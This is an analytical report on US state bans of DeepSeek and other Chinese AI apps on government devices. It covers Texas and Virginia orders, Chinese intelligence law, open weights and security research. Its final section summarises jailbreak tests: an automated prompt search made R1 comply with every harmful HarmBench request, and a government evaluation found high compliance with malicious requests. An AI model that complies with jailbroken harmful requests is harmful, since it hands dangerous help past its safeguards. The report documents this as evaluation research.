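# US governors' bans on DeepSeek and other Chinese AI apps on state devices

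## DeepSeek, state device bans and the TikTok precedent

On 31 January 2025 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas barred DeepSeek, a chatbot made by the Chinese AI company of the same name, from state-issued phones, computers and tablets. Texas was the first state to do this. The governors of New York, Virginia and Iowa had followed by 19 February, according to Fordham IPLJ's *TX, NY, VA, and IA State Governments Ban DeepSeek on Government Devices* (2025). By the end of the year, more than a dozen states had some restriction in force.

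Governors have given two reasons for the bans. The first is data security, because DeepSeek sends what an employee types to China, where the government may be able to access it. The second is technological competition with China, and a reluctance to let public offices depend on a rival's product. The strength of these reasons depends partly on who runs DeepSeek, how a state employee would come to use it, and what Chinese law requires of the company.

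### The company and its launch

*Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026) recounts that Liang Wenfeng, an engineer, launched DeepSeek in 2023 with profits from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded that uses mathematics and AI to pick investments. DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, did not close its first round of outside funding until June 2026, so a private investor had financed the company when governors acted in early 2025.

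DeepSeek has since taken state money. It raised a second round of 105.5 billion yuan (about $15 billion) in October 2026, and Griessel puts the share from state-owned investors at 27%. The state-owned telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom were among the backers. But according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), these investors bought into a holding partnership that Liang controls, and they have no voting rights. The exception is the national AI fund, which put about 980 million yuan into the first round outside that arrangement. In November 2026, IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) put Liang's direct and indirect stake at about 67.42%. By shareholding, DeepSeek is still its founder's company, but that has little bearing on whether the Chinese state could get data out of it.

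DeepSeek's app came out on 10 January 2025 and at first ran on the company's V3 model. On 20 January the company released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed on a par with o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. The company published R1 under the MIT License, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. The price drew as much attention as the quality. According to Fordham IPLJ, the company claimed to match o1 at between a twentieth and a fiftieth of the cost.

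Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) reported that the app passed ChatGPT on 27 January, a week after R1 appeared, to become the top-rated free app in Apple's US App Store. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell the same day because investors suspected that cheap models would need fewer chips. Griessel puts the loss in Nvidia's market value at $589 billion. Abbott issued his ban four days later.

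### Three ways of using DeepSeek

"Using DeepSeek" can mean three different things. Suppose a state revenue department employee wants a one-page summary of a taxpayer's file, which contains the person's name, address, Social Security number and ten years of income.

The obvious way is the hosted service: DeepSeek's own app, website or programming interface. The employee pastes in the file, and the text goes to servers that the company runs. DeepSeek states in its privacy policy that it stores user data in China, as Fordham IPLJ notes. From that moment the department has lost control of the file. It has no contract with the company, and it cannot check who reads the text or when anyone deletes it. (Security researchers also found flaws in the app itself, on which Virginia's governor rested much of the case for a ban.)

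The department could instead use R1's open weights, the numerical parameters that DeepSeek publishes for anyone to download. If the department's technicians install the model on their own server, the employee's file goes to a machine in the same building and DeepSeek receives nothing. The full model needs expensive hardware, but DeepSeek also released six smaller models, trained on R1's outputs, that run on much cheaper machines. A state could also rent the model from a US cloud company that hosts the weights. The file would then go to that company, which is bound by US law and its contract with the state.

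A downloaded DeepSeek model still reflects its training, and users have received answers on Taiwan that repeat the Chinese government's position. This is a reason to be careful with what the model writes, but it doesn't affect where the taxpayer's file ends up.

Some third-party products also run on a DeepSeek model. The employee might upload the file to a document tool from a US software firm. If the firm runs the weights on American servers, the file stays on them. If the tool calls DeepSeek's programming interface, the file goes on to China, and the employee cannot tell from the screen which is happening. Third-party use of DeepSeek's models is no longer rare. In October 2026, a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in the week after its release on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach models from many companies.

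The data-security argument applies in full to DeepSeek's hosted service. It applies to a third-party product only if the seller passes text on to DeepSeek, and it hardly applies to model weights run on a state's own server. A governor who bars "DeepSeek" without saying which of these the ban covers has either left a gap in the ban or banned more than the argument justifies.

### How a device ban works

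A governor heads a state's executive branch and can tell its agencies what software to use. The governor may issue an executive order, which is a formal written command that binds the whole branch, or a directive, which is a less formal instruction to one agency, often published as a press release.

Iowa's TikTok ban shows how little a governor needs to do to ban an app from state devices. In late 2022, Governor Kim Reynolds directed the state's Office of the Chief Information Officer to ban TikTok on all state-owned devices. The directive, which took effect immediately, also barred state agencies from having TikTok accounts. Her office announced it in a statement of a few short paragraphs.

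A state's IT agency usually manages staff phones and laptops from a central console, so it can delete an app and stop anyone from reinstalling it. It can also block the app's web addresses on state networks, since people can use a chatbot in any browser. A network block also applies to personal phones on the office Wi-Fi. The New York and Virginia bans covered networks as well as devices.

Private citizens and businesses can still use the app. In most states, state employees can also use it on their personal phones outside working hours, though Texas extends its rules to personal devices that employees use for state work. The legislature and the courts are outside the governor's chain of command. No filter stops an employee from photographing a document and uploading the picture from home, and the ban can do little more than make that a breach of the rules.

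Governors can ban these apps quickly because the bans cover only state devices. Much like any employer, a state can bar an app from its own equipment without first proving that the app's maker did anything wrong.

### The TikTok bans

Before the DeepSeek bans, many governors had banned TikTok from state devices. The video app was then owned by ByteDance, a Chinese company, and the governors acted in 2022 and 2023 because they feared the Chinese government could use it to collect Americans' data. Congress also banned it from federal devices. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the No TikTok on Government Devices Act in 2020, and the Senate passed it that August, but it became law only on 29 December 2022, when President Biden signed it as part of a large spending bill. The act bars federal employees from downloading or using TikTok on government devices and requires agencies to remove it, with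 exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

After the device bans on TikTok, Congress passed a law in 2024 to ban the app nationwide unless ByteDance sold it. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, President Trump suspended enforcement for 75 days. When DeepSeek's app rose rapidly in the download charts a week later, governors' offices already had a tested template for an order, and IT agencies knew how to carry out such an order.

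In February 2025, Eva Galperin, director of cybersecurity at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, compared the DeepSeek and TikTok bans in StateScoop's *Why state efforts to ban DeepSeek are different from the TikTok bans*. She called device bans "incredibly common" and "quite reasonable and prudent". She explained that governments vet most software before installing it and usually sign an agreement with the seller on where the data may be stored and who may see it. A free app that an employee downloads on impulse comes with no such agreement.

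She saw a difference in the politics around the bans. She thought earlier bans came from real concern about government systems. By February 2025, the federal government was singling out Chinese products while giving the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's temporary cost-cutting body, access to the personal and financial records of millions of Americans. She thought states were acting because federal data protection was so poor, and that they should not limit themselves to Chinese apps.

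I think no state governor opened those federal records, so the charge of a double standard applies to the federal government rather than to the states.

New York's ban came from Kathy Hochul, a Democrat with no role in the Trump administration. Galperin's advice to look beyond China is more convincing. StateScoop cites Texas as an example of the broader approach because Abbott banned the social media app RedNote and others along with DeepSeek, but those apps were also Chinese.

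A careless employee can also disclose far more through DeepSeek than through TikTok, because people mostly watch TikTok but give a chatbot their work. TikTok depended on ByteDance to operate, but anyone can run R1 without DeepSeek, so an order copied from the TikTok bans does not quite suit R1.

### What Chinese law requires

The concern about data in China rests mainly on the National Intelligence Law of June 2017, amended in 2018. Under Article 7, organisations and citizens must "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", in the translation used in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017). They must also keep secret what they learn about that work. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to demand this help. Under Articles 16 and 17, officials may question people, examine their files and commandeer communications equipment and buildings.

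Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese policing, worried most about the law's omissions. It does not define "intelligence" or state a right to refuse. Officials may punish people who "obstruct" intelligence work, but the law does not distinguish obstruction from failure to help. A company may complain if an agency exceeds its powers, perhaps only to the agency itself, and the law provides no way to suspend a demand or to sue. American companies also receive secret demands for data, but Tanner points out that many have challenged them in federal court.

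Scholars disagree about how far the duty goes. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University argued in the *Financial Times* that Article 7 is "often misunderstood" and that intelligence work under the law must be defensive. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) responded that the idea of ordinary citizens defending the nation against unspecified threats has a bloody history in China. Tanner had earlier interpreted the law as a shift from defence to offence.

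In 2024, Jeremy Daum made a more careful sceptical case in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter*. Daum doubts that the drafters meant Article 7 to require active spying. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and Article 11 describes intelligence as information about foreign-linked conduct that endangers China's security. A US state's tax files don't fit that description well. But Daum accepts that a company would struggle to resist a direct request from the security services, regardless of the statute.

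A May 2017 draft of the law listed "enterprises" among those who must help, but the final text has only "organisations". Tanner took this as a softening, but doubted its practical value. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, takes it as a deliberate choice to cover every kind of organisation. Carlsson also concludes that the law can reach the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parent companies. But she agrees with Daum on the main point, that the duty to help is older than the law and comes from the power of the party-state, which courts do little to check.

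Much of this dispute does not apply to DeepSeek. The hard cases concern subsidiaries abroad and Chinese citizens overseas, while DeepSeek is a Chinese company that has its headquarters and stores its users' data in China. On either reading, it could hardly refuse a direct request. Chinese agencies therefore have the power to obtain the data, but this is not evidence that any of them has used it.

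The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, adds more specific powers. Tanner describes a general duty on network operators to cooperate with the police and state security, and a requirement to store key business and personal data in China. But Article 2, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the law only to networks within the People's Republic. That includes DeepSeek's servers in China but not a copy of R1 on a server in Ohio, and DeepSeek has no record of what anyone types into that copy.

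## Texas: the first ban and its extension to other Chinese companies

Abbott's order of 31 January 2025 named one chatbot, DeepSeek, along with two social media apps, RedNote and Lemon8, and three stock-trading apps, Webull, Tiger Brokers and Moomoo. In the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (2025), Abbott said Texas would not let the Chinese Communist Party "infiltrate our state's critical infrastructure through data-harvesting AI and social media apps". He wanted to prevent Chinese espionage against agencies and employees that handle infrastructure, intellectual property and personal information.

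That reason fits DeepSeek, because staff give a chatbot their documents, but it fits the trading apps less well. An employee who buys shares through Moomoo gives the company bank details and a record of trades, but no state files. A foreign intelligence service might want to know which officials have money problems, but to prevent that Texas would need to keep officials off these apps altogether, and the order covers only devices they use for work. Abbott gave no separate reason for including the trading apps.

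The order applied to employees and contractors, and to personal devices they use for state work. A consultant who reads state email on her own phone must delete DeepSeek from it or read the email on another device.

### The China directives of November 2024

Ten weeks earlier, Abbott had issued four directives on China. In one, he told the state police to arrest anyone running Chinese operations to force dissidents home. In another, he told emergency and utility officials to prepare for attacks on infrastructure. The other two dealt with the state's own business.

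One of these, *Executive Order No. GA-48* (Abbott, 2024), required companies bidding for state contracts to certify that they were on neither of two federal lists of Chinese companies that Washington considers a security risk, and that no "foreign adversary" government owned or controlled them. The order also barred state employees from accepting gifts from groups associated with "foreign adversary" countries and from travelling to those countries for work. Abbott justified it partly by citing Chinese organisations' duty to support intelligence work, though he attributed that duty to China's National Security Law rather than its National Intelligence Law.

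The last directive barred state agencies from making new investments in China and required them to sell existing ones at the first opportunity, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs State Agencies To Divest Portfolios From China* (2024). Abbott's reason was the financial risk created by Beijing's "belligerent actions" in the region. Data security cannot explain this directive, because owning shares in a Chinese company doesn't give that company Texans' records. The DeepSeek ban was part of a wider effort to reduce the state's dealings with China, and Abbott did not cite any particular fault in the app when he announced it.

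### How the prohibited technologies list works

Abbott could ban DeepSeek under existing rules. After he banned TikTok from state devices in December 2022, the state police and the Department of Information Resources, Texas's IT agency, drew up a plan for barring other products. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Model Security Plan for Prohibited Technologies* (2023) initially listed 18 names. Twelve were software products or developers, including WeChat and the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, and six were hardware makers such as Huawei. The list also covers any subsidiary or affiliate of a listed company.

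Once a product is on the list, each agency must remove it from its devices and block it on its networks. Employees may not do state business, such as reading state email or opening a state database, on a personal device that has the product installed. But the Texas A&M University System's *Prohibited Technology FAQs* let employees use such a phone to approve a login, or to call and text colleagues about work that isn't confidential.

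Only the head of an agency can grant an exception, which must be for law enforcement or another "legitimate business" use. The head must report each exception to the IT agency. Texas A&M (2024) allows one for research that depends on a listed product, if the researchers have an approved plan to protect campus data. The Daily Cougar (2026) reported that University of Houston faculty can request one for a course that requires a listed product.

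Texas has a second, shorter list of "covered applications" under a 2023 law, which includes TikTok, RedNote and Lemon8. According to the Texas Department of Information Resources, this law binds courts, cities and counties as well as state agencies. The longer list binds only state agencies and public universities. If the aim is to protect data, the broader restriction covers the wrong apps, because a county clerk may not open RedNote on a county computer, but neither list stops the clerk from pasting court records into DeepSeek.

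The order did not specify whether "DeepSeek" meant the app or everything the company makes. Five days later, McLarty (2025), a security official at the Texas A&M System, wrote in *Updated Prohibited Technology Guidance* that the state had not clarified whether the ban included the downloadable model. He presumed that it did, because the list covers developers as well as software, and told the system's campuses to keep the model off their machines. The state transport department's *Prohibited Technologies List* (TxDOT, 2026) also treats DeepSeek as a banned developer, and warns that its list of individual products is incomplete. But UT Austin's *Prohibited Technology and Covered Applications* names "DeepSeek (app)".

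A researcher at Texas A&M thus needs an exception to run R1 on a laboratory server with no internet connection, while a colleague at UT Austin could reasonably think the ban doesn't apply. McLarty's reading fits the words of the list better, but it extends the ban further than the data-security argument supports.

### The 26 additions of January 2026

Texas left the list unchanged for almost a year. On 20 January 2026, Abbott put Texas Cyber Command, a state cybersecurity agency created in June 2025, in charge of finding new products to ban (Abbott, 2026). Six days later he added 26 names to the list. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas’ Prohibited Technologies List* (2026) attributes the choice to a "threat assessment" by the new agency, but gives no finding about any of the companies. Abbott again cited data collection, saying that hostile adversaries "harvest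 user data" through AI, other applications and hardware.

The table sorts the additions by their main business and compares each group with that reason.

| Kind of company | Added in January 2026 | Fit with data security |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Alibaba, Baichuan, Baidu, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, iFlytek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun, Zhipu | Strong for hosted services, weak for open weights |
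| Facial recognition, cameras and scanners | CloudWalk, Megvii, NucTech, SenseTime, Uniview, Yitu | Strong if the equipment is on a network |
| Phones and routers | TP-Link, Xiaomi | Strong |
| Drones and laser sensors | Autel, RoboSense, Wuhan Geosun | Moderate: they can record images or maps of sites |
| Televisions | Hisense, TCL | Moderate: a connected set may have a microphone |
| Online retail | PDD (Temu and Pinduoduo), Shein | Weak: the apps collect shoppers' data, not state files |
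| Batteries | CATL, Gotion | Very weak |

The AI developers are the easiest group to justify banning. For a year, a Texas employee who could not use DeepSeek could have pasted the same file into Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, with much the same risk. Alibaba, Moonshot and several of the others also publish open weights, so the question McLarty raised about R1 now applies to many more models.

Routers are also a reasonable target because an office's internet traffic passes through them. However, Stephen F. Austin State University's *Prohibited Technologies & Covered Applications (Texas DIR)* tells staff that the rules do not cover home routers, so an employee may connect to university systems through a TP-Link router at home. Inspecting every employee's home would be impractical, but the exemption leaves the traffic of people who work from home outside the ban.

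Batteries are the hardest to explain, because a battery cell stores no files. A large battery on the electricity grid has control software that an attacker might use to cause a blackout, and Abbott's November 2024 directive on infrastructure addressed such attacks. So there may be a security reason for listing CATL, but it is the risk of sabotage rather than data harvesting. Economic rivalry would explain the choice just as well, since CATL is the world's largest maker of batteries for electric cars. The retailers and television makers also look more like commercial competitors than likely routes to state files.

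*Texas governor bars state employees from using Shein, Alibaba products* (Rozen, 2026) noted that the Trump administration, which Abbott supports, was then trying not to antagonise Beijing after an October truce in their trade and technology dispute. So if rivalry with China was a motive, Texas was not simply following Washington.

Caixin's *Texas Doubles Down on China Tech Ban, Adding AI and E-Commerce Giants* (2026) put the new total at 50 Chinese firms. The list has 50 names, but one is the Russian firm Kaspersky and several are products of companies also on the list, such as Tencent's WeChat. Under a 2025 law, public universities also may not sign or renew contracts for education software on the Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board's *Prohibited Software/Applications/Developers* list, which includes DeepSeek and many of the same companies.

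### The competition argument

Abbott did not mention competition with China in either announcement, but members of Congress raised it. On 6 February 2025, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from federal devices. LaHood said in *Gottheimer, LaHood Introduce New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Americans from DeepSeek* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2025) that the "technology race" with the Chinese Communist Party "is not one the United States can afford to lose". He wanted Congress to "ensure American leadership in AI" as well as protect data.

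In a letter on 3 March, Gottheimer and LaHood urged 47 governors and the mayor of Washington, D.C., to pass their own bans, according to an NBC News story in Wirepoints' *U.S. Rep. Darin LaHood encourages governors to ban DeepSeek on government devices*. Gottheimer and LaHood (2025) no longer mentioned the technology race. They argued only that DeepSeek exposed contracts, documents and financial records to the Chinese state, and cited research linking its code to China Mobile. They were also more cautious than in February, when Gottheimer had claimed there was evidence that the Chinese Communist Party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' data. In March they wrote only that it "could" do so.

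LaHood's argument about competition can be made more fully. The country that leads in AI may gain great economic and military advantages. People who use a company's model help that company by paying for it, supplying text that improves it, or making it more familiar to other buyers. A state government should not give this help to a rival country's developers, especially if they built their models by copying American ones.

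The charge of copying concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers so that it produces similar ones. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to its Claude models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service. It accepted that distillation is otherwise common and legitimate, and that AI companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

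The US government has since sided with the companies. Moon (2026), in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, reported in September that the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and others. Blackwood (2026), in *US agencies accuse six Chinese AI firms*, counted six firms. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported that OpenAI accused Moonshot of widespread distillation later that month.

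China's commerce ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless. A ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. After US officials accused Moonshot of stealing intellectual property for its Kimi K3 model, some independent researchers said that evidence was lacking, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

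The case against DeepSeek is more specific than the case against K3 because Anthropic gives figures, although Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Even if every accusation is true, a device ban is a poor remedy. Developers distill a model by accessing an American company's service, and deleting DeepSeek from a Texas official's phone doesn't prevent that. Anthropic's report also can't be the reason for the Texas list, because Abbott had added Moonshot and MiniMax four weeks before the report appeared.

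The ban also does almost no direct harm to DeepSeek as a competitor. State employees are a tiny part of the market, and the app is free, so the company loses no subscription income when Texas removes it. Anyone outside government can still download the model's weights, and companies that run them on their own servers pay DeepSeek nothing.

A defender of the bans could reply that governments influence other buyers. A bank or hospital may avoid a product that its state has called a security threat, and a contractor may find it simpler to ban the product for all its staff than to police the devices they use for state work. Something similar happened in Idaho after the US Department of Energy barred DeepSeek, including its open weights, from its own devices. *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025* (Ewart and Nomura, 2025) announced that the University of Idaho had restricted DeepSeek's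 services across its networks to protect its standing in federally funded research.

This reply is plausible for organisations that depend on government money, but there is little sign of a wider effect. Hsiao found in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (July 2026) that prominent US developers were building products on Chinese open models. Three months later, when more than a dozen states already had restrictions, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash topped the usage figures on OpenRouter. Use might have grown even faster without the bans, but nobody has shown that it would.

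### The court ruling on Texas's TikTok ban

The only court test of the Texas rules concerned TikTok and came before the DeepSeek order. In July 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, sued Abbott on behalf of a coalition of academics and other researchers. It argued that the ban violated the First Amendment rights of professors at public universities, who could no longer use TikTok for research and teaching on state devices or networks. One member of the coalition, a University of North Texas professor, had suspended research projects and could not assign some classwork, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Federal judge upholds Texas’ TikTok ban on state-owned devices*.

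Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the case, *Coalition for Indep. Technology Research v. Abbott*, on 11 December 2023. Extracts in Reason's *Texas's Ban on TikTok Use by Government Employees on Government Computers Upheld* show that his ruling depended heavily on how he classified the ban. The coalition called it a restraint on what public employees may say, which a state would find hard to defend, but Pitman treated it as a rule about the state's own property. State devices and networks are a "nonpublic forum", meaning government property that the public has no general right to use for speech. A state may restrict speech there if the restriction is reasonable and does not target a point of view.

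Pitman found that the ban met both conditions. It applied to all state employees, whatever they wanted to say, and they could still use TikTok on personal devices that did not connect to state networks. He contrasted it with Montana's statewide ban on TikTok, which another federal judge had blocked. The coalition objected that nobody had fully verified the concerns about TikTok's data practices, but Pitman answered that Texas did not have to wait for harm to occur before acting.

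He accepted that the ban prevented some research and teaching on state equipment, but said that a restriction need not be the most reasonable one available. Jameel Jaffer, director of the Knight First Amendment Institute, responded in its *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Texas TikTok Ban* that restricting research on a major platform was not a "sensible or constitutionally permissible" way to deal with its data collection. The objection has some force, because researchers who study TikTok's data practices could help the state judge the risk. The coalition does not seem to have appealed, since the institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Abbott* page marks the case as concluded and lists filings only in the district court.

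A challenge to the DeepSeek ban would probably be harder to win than the TikTok challenge, because a professor can apply for an exception to study DeepSeek, while the 2023 law allows no research exception for TikTok. The growth of the list could help a challenger a little. Pitman counted it in Texas's favour that the state had banned only one app, about which it had "legitimate data security concerns", and Abbott has since listed two battery makers and a clothes retailer. The ruling also depends on data security being the state's purpose. If the aim were to keep customers from a Chinese competitor, Texas would find it harder to argue that the ban relates to what state-issued phones are for.

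## Virginia: a ban argued from security research

Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia, a Republican, banned DeepSeek from state devices on 11 February 2025, eleven days after Abbott did. Abbott had cited no particular fault in the app, but Youngkin's Executive Order 46, *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (Governor of Virginia, 2025), cites four findings by security researchers about DeepSeek's login code, iPhone app, AI model and servers.

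Youngkin's stated aim was to "safeguard our operations and information from the Chinese Communist Party" (Governor of Virginia, *Governor Glenn Youngkin Bans DeepSeek AI on State Devices and State-Run Networks*, 2025). The order does not mention competition with China. His case therefore depends on data security, and anyone can check it against the original research.

### What Executive Order 46 forbids

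Employees and contract staff of state agencies may not download or use DeepSeek's chatbot, or any of the company's other applications, on a government-issued device. People and companies with state contracts may not do so on equipment the state owns or leases. The only exception is for public safety, and the Secretary of Public Safety and Homeland Security must certify it. In Texas, by contrast, an agency head can approve any "legitimate business" use.

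Youngkin gave staff one day, until 12 February, to delete the app from state devices. He told the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) to restrict access to DeepSeek's apps and websites, and required each executive branch agency to confirm in writing by 18 February that it had complied.

The order also bans everyone, including visitors on their own phones, from using DeepSeek on state wireless networks. It doesn't mention wired networks, whereas the state's law against TikTok and WeChat, in the Code of Virginia's *Prohibited applications and websites* (2023), covers both. The difference probably matters little, since VITA can block a website on either.

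Executive Order 46 leaves a bigger gap on personal devices. Texas bars DeepSeek from any phone that an employee uses for state work, while Virginia bars it from a personal phone only when the phone is on the state's Wi-Fi. A revenue department employee who switches her own phone to mobile data could paste a taxpayer's file into DeepSeek without breaching the order, though she would probably breach confidentiality rules.

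The order binds executive branch agencies and the offices of the governor and cabinet secretaries. Other state bodies must comply in the way that "best suits" their technology and network security.

### How universities read the order

James Madison University told its staff to delete the app but said that the order did not cover students. Its chief information officer, Bryan (2025), wrote in *Executive Order Bans the Use of DeepSeek* that the university would therefore not block DeepSeek on its networks. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that "no person" may use DeepSeek on state wireless networks, although the university may have relied on its discretion over how to comply.

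George Mason University's *DeepSeek AI Ban on University Devices and Networks* (2025) applies the ban's wording literally. It bars students from using DeepSeek on university networks, even on their own phones. A staff phone counts as university equipment only if the university owns it, so a phone that an employee buys with a work stipend doesn't count. Virginia Tech blocked DeepSeek on its wired and wireless networks and warned students and staff that they could face disciplinary action.

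James Madison later tightened its wording. Its *Fall 2025 Welcome Letter* (2025) described DeepSeek as "forbidden" on university computers and the network, and no longer mentioned an exemption for students. The data-security case for blocking students is weak, since most students hold no state files. None of the four findings is evidence that the app on a student's phone can reach other devices on the same network.

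Universities also had to decide whether the ban covered R1's open weights. Virginia Tech's *Commonwealth of Virginia Executive Order restricts access to DeepSeek* (2025) treats it as a ban on the website and the app, and refers researchers who work with downloaded models to the university's computing centre for guidance. The order's wording supports this reading, because Youngkin banned "applications" and weights are a file that other software has to load. Texas, by contrast, lists DeepSeek as a developer, which led McLarty to presume that the model was banned too.

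### The order under Governor Spanberger

Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, succeeded Youngkin on 17 January 2026 and rescinded his Executive Order 47 the same day. The Governor of Virginia's *Executive Actions* lists her orders up to late October 2026, and none of the titles refers to Executive Order 46. By its own terms, that order remains in force until a governor amends or rescinds it.

VITA's *Commonwealth of Virginia Enterprise Architecture Standard (EA-225)* still listed the DeepSeek ban as guidance in November 2026 but marked an earlier Youngkin order on AI as rescinded, so the ban almost certainly stands. However, the 2023 law names only ByteDance and Tencent, so Spanberger could probably end the DeepSeek ban by executive order.

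### The website and the iPhone app

The table sorts the four findings by the part of DeepSeek that the researchers examined.

| Finding cited by Youngkin | Part examined | Fixed? | Applies to open weights run in the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that could send login data to China Mobile | Web version of the app | Unclear | No |
| Apple's encryption requirement switched off | iPhone app | Unclear | No |
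| Database with over a million log lines open to the public | Company's servers | Yes, before the order | No |
| 100% jailbreak success rate | R1 model | No, later models were also vulnerable | Yes |

Feroot Security, a Canadian cybersecurity company, discovered the China Mobile code when its researchers deciphered a heavily disguised script on DeepSeek's web login page. They found links to systems that China Mobile uses to check people's identities. In 2019, US regulators had refused to let China Mobile, a state-owned company that later invested in DeepSeek, operate in the United States because of its ties to the Chinese state.

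The Associated Press asked two university experts, Joel Reardon in Calgary and Serge Egelman at Berkeley, to check the discovery, and both confirmed the links (Tau, 2025, *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile*). But when they tested logins in North America, nobody saw the code send anything to China Mobile. Reardon thought the code was probably active for some users or some login methods. It might, for example, let China Mobile customers sign in with their phone numbers, though the researchers did not establish this.

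Feroot's chief executive, Ivan Tsarynny, told the Associated Press it was "hard to believe that something like this was accidental". Tsarynny (2025) was more cautious in *Feroot Research Uncovers DeepSeek’s Connection to Chinese State-Owned Telecom*, writing only that the code "could potentially send" login information.

Youngkin was similarly careful to call the code "capable of" sending login data. But he said it was in "the DeepSeek application", and the researchers had examined only the web version, not the phone app. The finding also concerns login details rather than the text people type, which DeepSeek already stores in China. A link to China Mobile therefore adds little to what the Chinese state could demand.

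The second finding does concern the phone app. NowSecure (2025), a company that tests mobile apps, ran DeepSeek's app on iPhones and other Apple devices and recorded what it sent. Apple's built-in App Transport Security stops apps from sending data over unencrypted connections, but DeepSeek had switched it off for the whole app. When a user first opened the app, it sent details such as the device's language and operating system without encryption, so anyone monitoring the network could read or change them. The IT department at the University of Waterloo in Canada said in *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025) that it had confirmed the lack of encryption.

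The leak was narrower than Youngkin suggested when he warned that it could expose "sensitive information". NowSecure describes the unencrypted data as registration and device details, and its list of the addresses the app contacted shows that chats went to an encrypted one. An eavesdropper could have learned that an employee had DeepSeek on an iPhone set to English, but could not have read the taxpayer's file.

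NowSecure also found faults that Youngkin did not mention. The app encrypted some data with an outdated method and a key written into its own code. It stored usernames and passwords where someone holding the unlocked phone might recover them. It sent device data to Volcengine, a cloud service owned by ByteDance, whose apps Youngkin had banned from state devices in 2022.

Device data can be more revealing than it looks. NowSecure gives the example of two people who ask a chatbot the same question about nanoparticles. One looks like a student writing a paper. The other looks like a good target for espionage because they are using a new iPad connected to FirstNet, the American network for emergency services. NowSecure accepts that many apps collect such data, which supports Galperin's advice that states look beyond Chinese products.

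DeepSeek could correct the encryption faults in an update, and may have done so since NowSecure published its report on 6 February 2025. But the company stores users' input in China, and no update to the app would change that.

### The exposed database

Wiz, a cloud-security company, looked for weaknesses in DeepSeek's systems that an outsider could find from the internet. It listed about 30 public DeepSeek web addresses and checked them for unusual open connections. Within minutes it found a database that required no password. The researchers could read its contents by typing commands into a web browser.

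One table had more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January 2025. They included users' chats in plain text, secret keys that give software access to DeepSeek's systems, and records of how those systems worked. Wiz thought an intruder might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server, but for ethical reasons did not test this. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database. Fortune (2025) dates Wiz's announcement to 29 January, so DeepSeek had fixed the problem almost two weeks before Youngkin signed his order.

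Of the four findings, this one supports the ban most strongly because it is the only one that involved text users had typed. Anyone who found the database, not just someone working for the Chinese state, could have read their chats. Many of the million entries may have been technical records rather than conversations, and Wiz does not report how many users were affected or whether anyone else accessed the database before its researchers did. Still, a company that left chats open to the public is a poor choice for handling taxpayers' files, even after fixing the flaw.

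### The jailbreak tests

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Singer, Karbasi and colleagues at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 with 50 requests chosen at random from HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful tasks, including cybercrime and misinformation. For each request, a program searched automatically for a prompt that would make the model comply. The researchers used software to detect refusals and had people verify the jailbreaks. R1 complied with all 50 requests, and the test cost less than $50.

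Youngkin quoted the 100% figure without the results for other models. In the same test, attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded 26% of the time, and the rates for the remaining models ranged from 36% to 96%, according to SecurityWeek. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* reported that the 96% rate was for Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta. The test used 50 requests, so attacks succeeded two more times against R1 than against Llama, which Virginia's order does not cover.

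Later tests are stronger evidence that DeepSeek is worse than its American rivals. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models.

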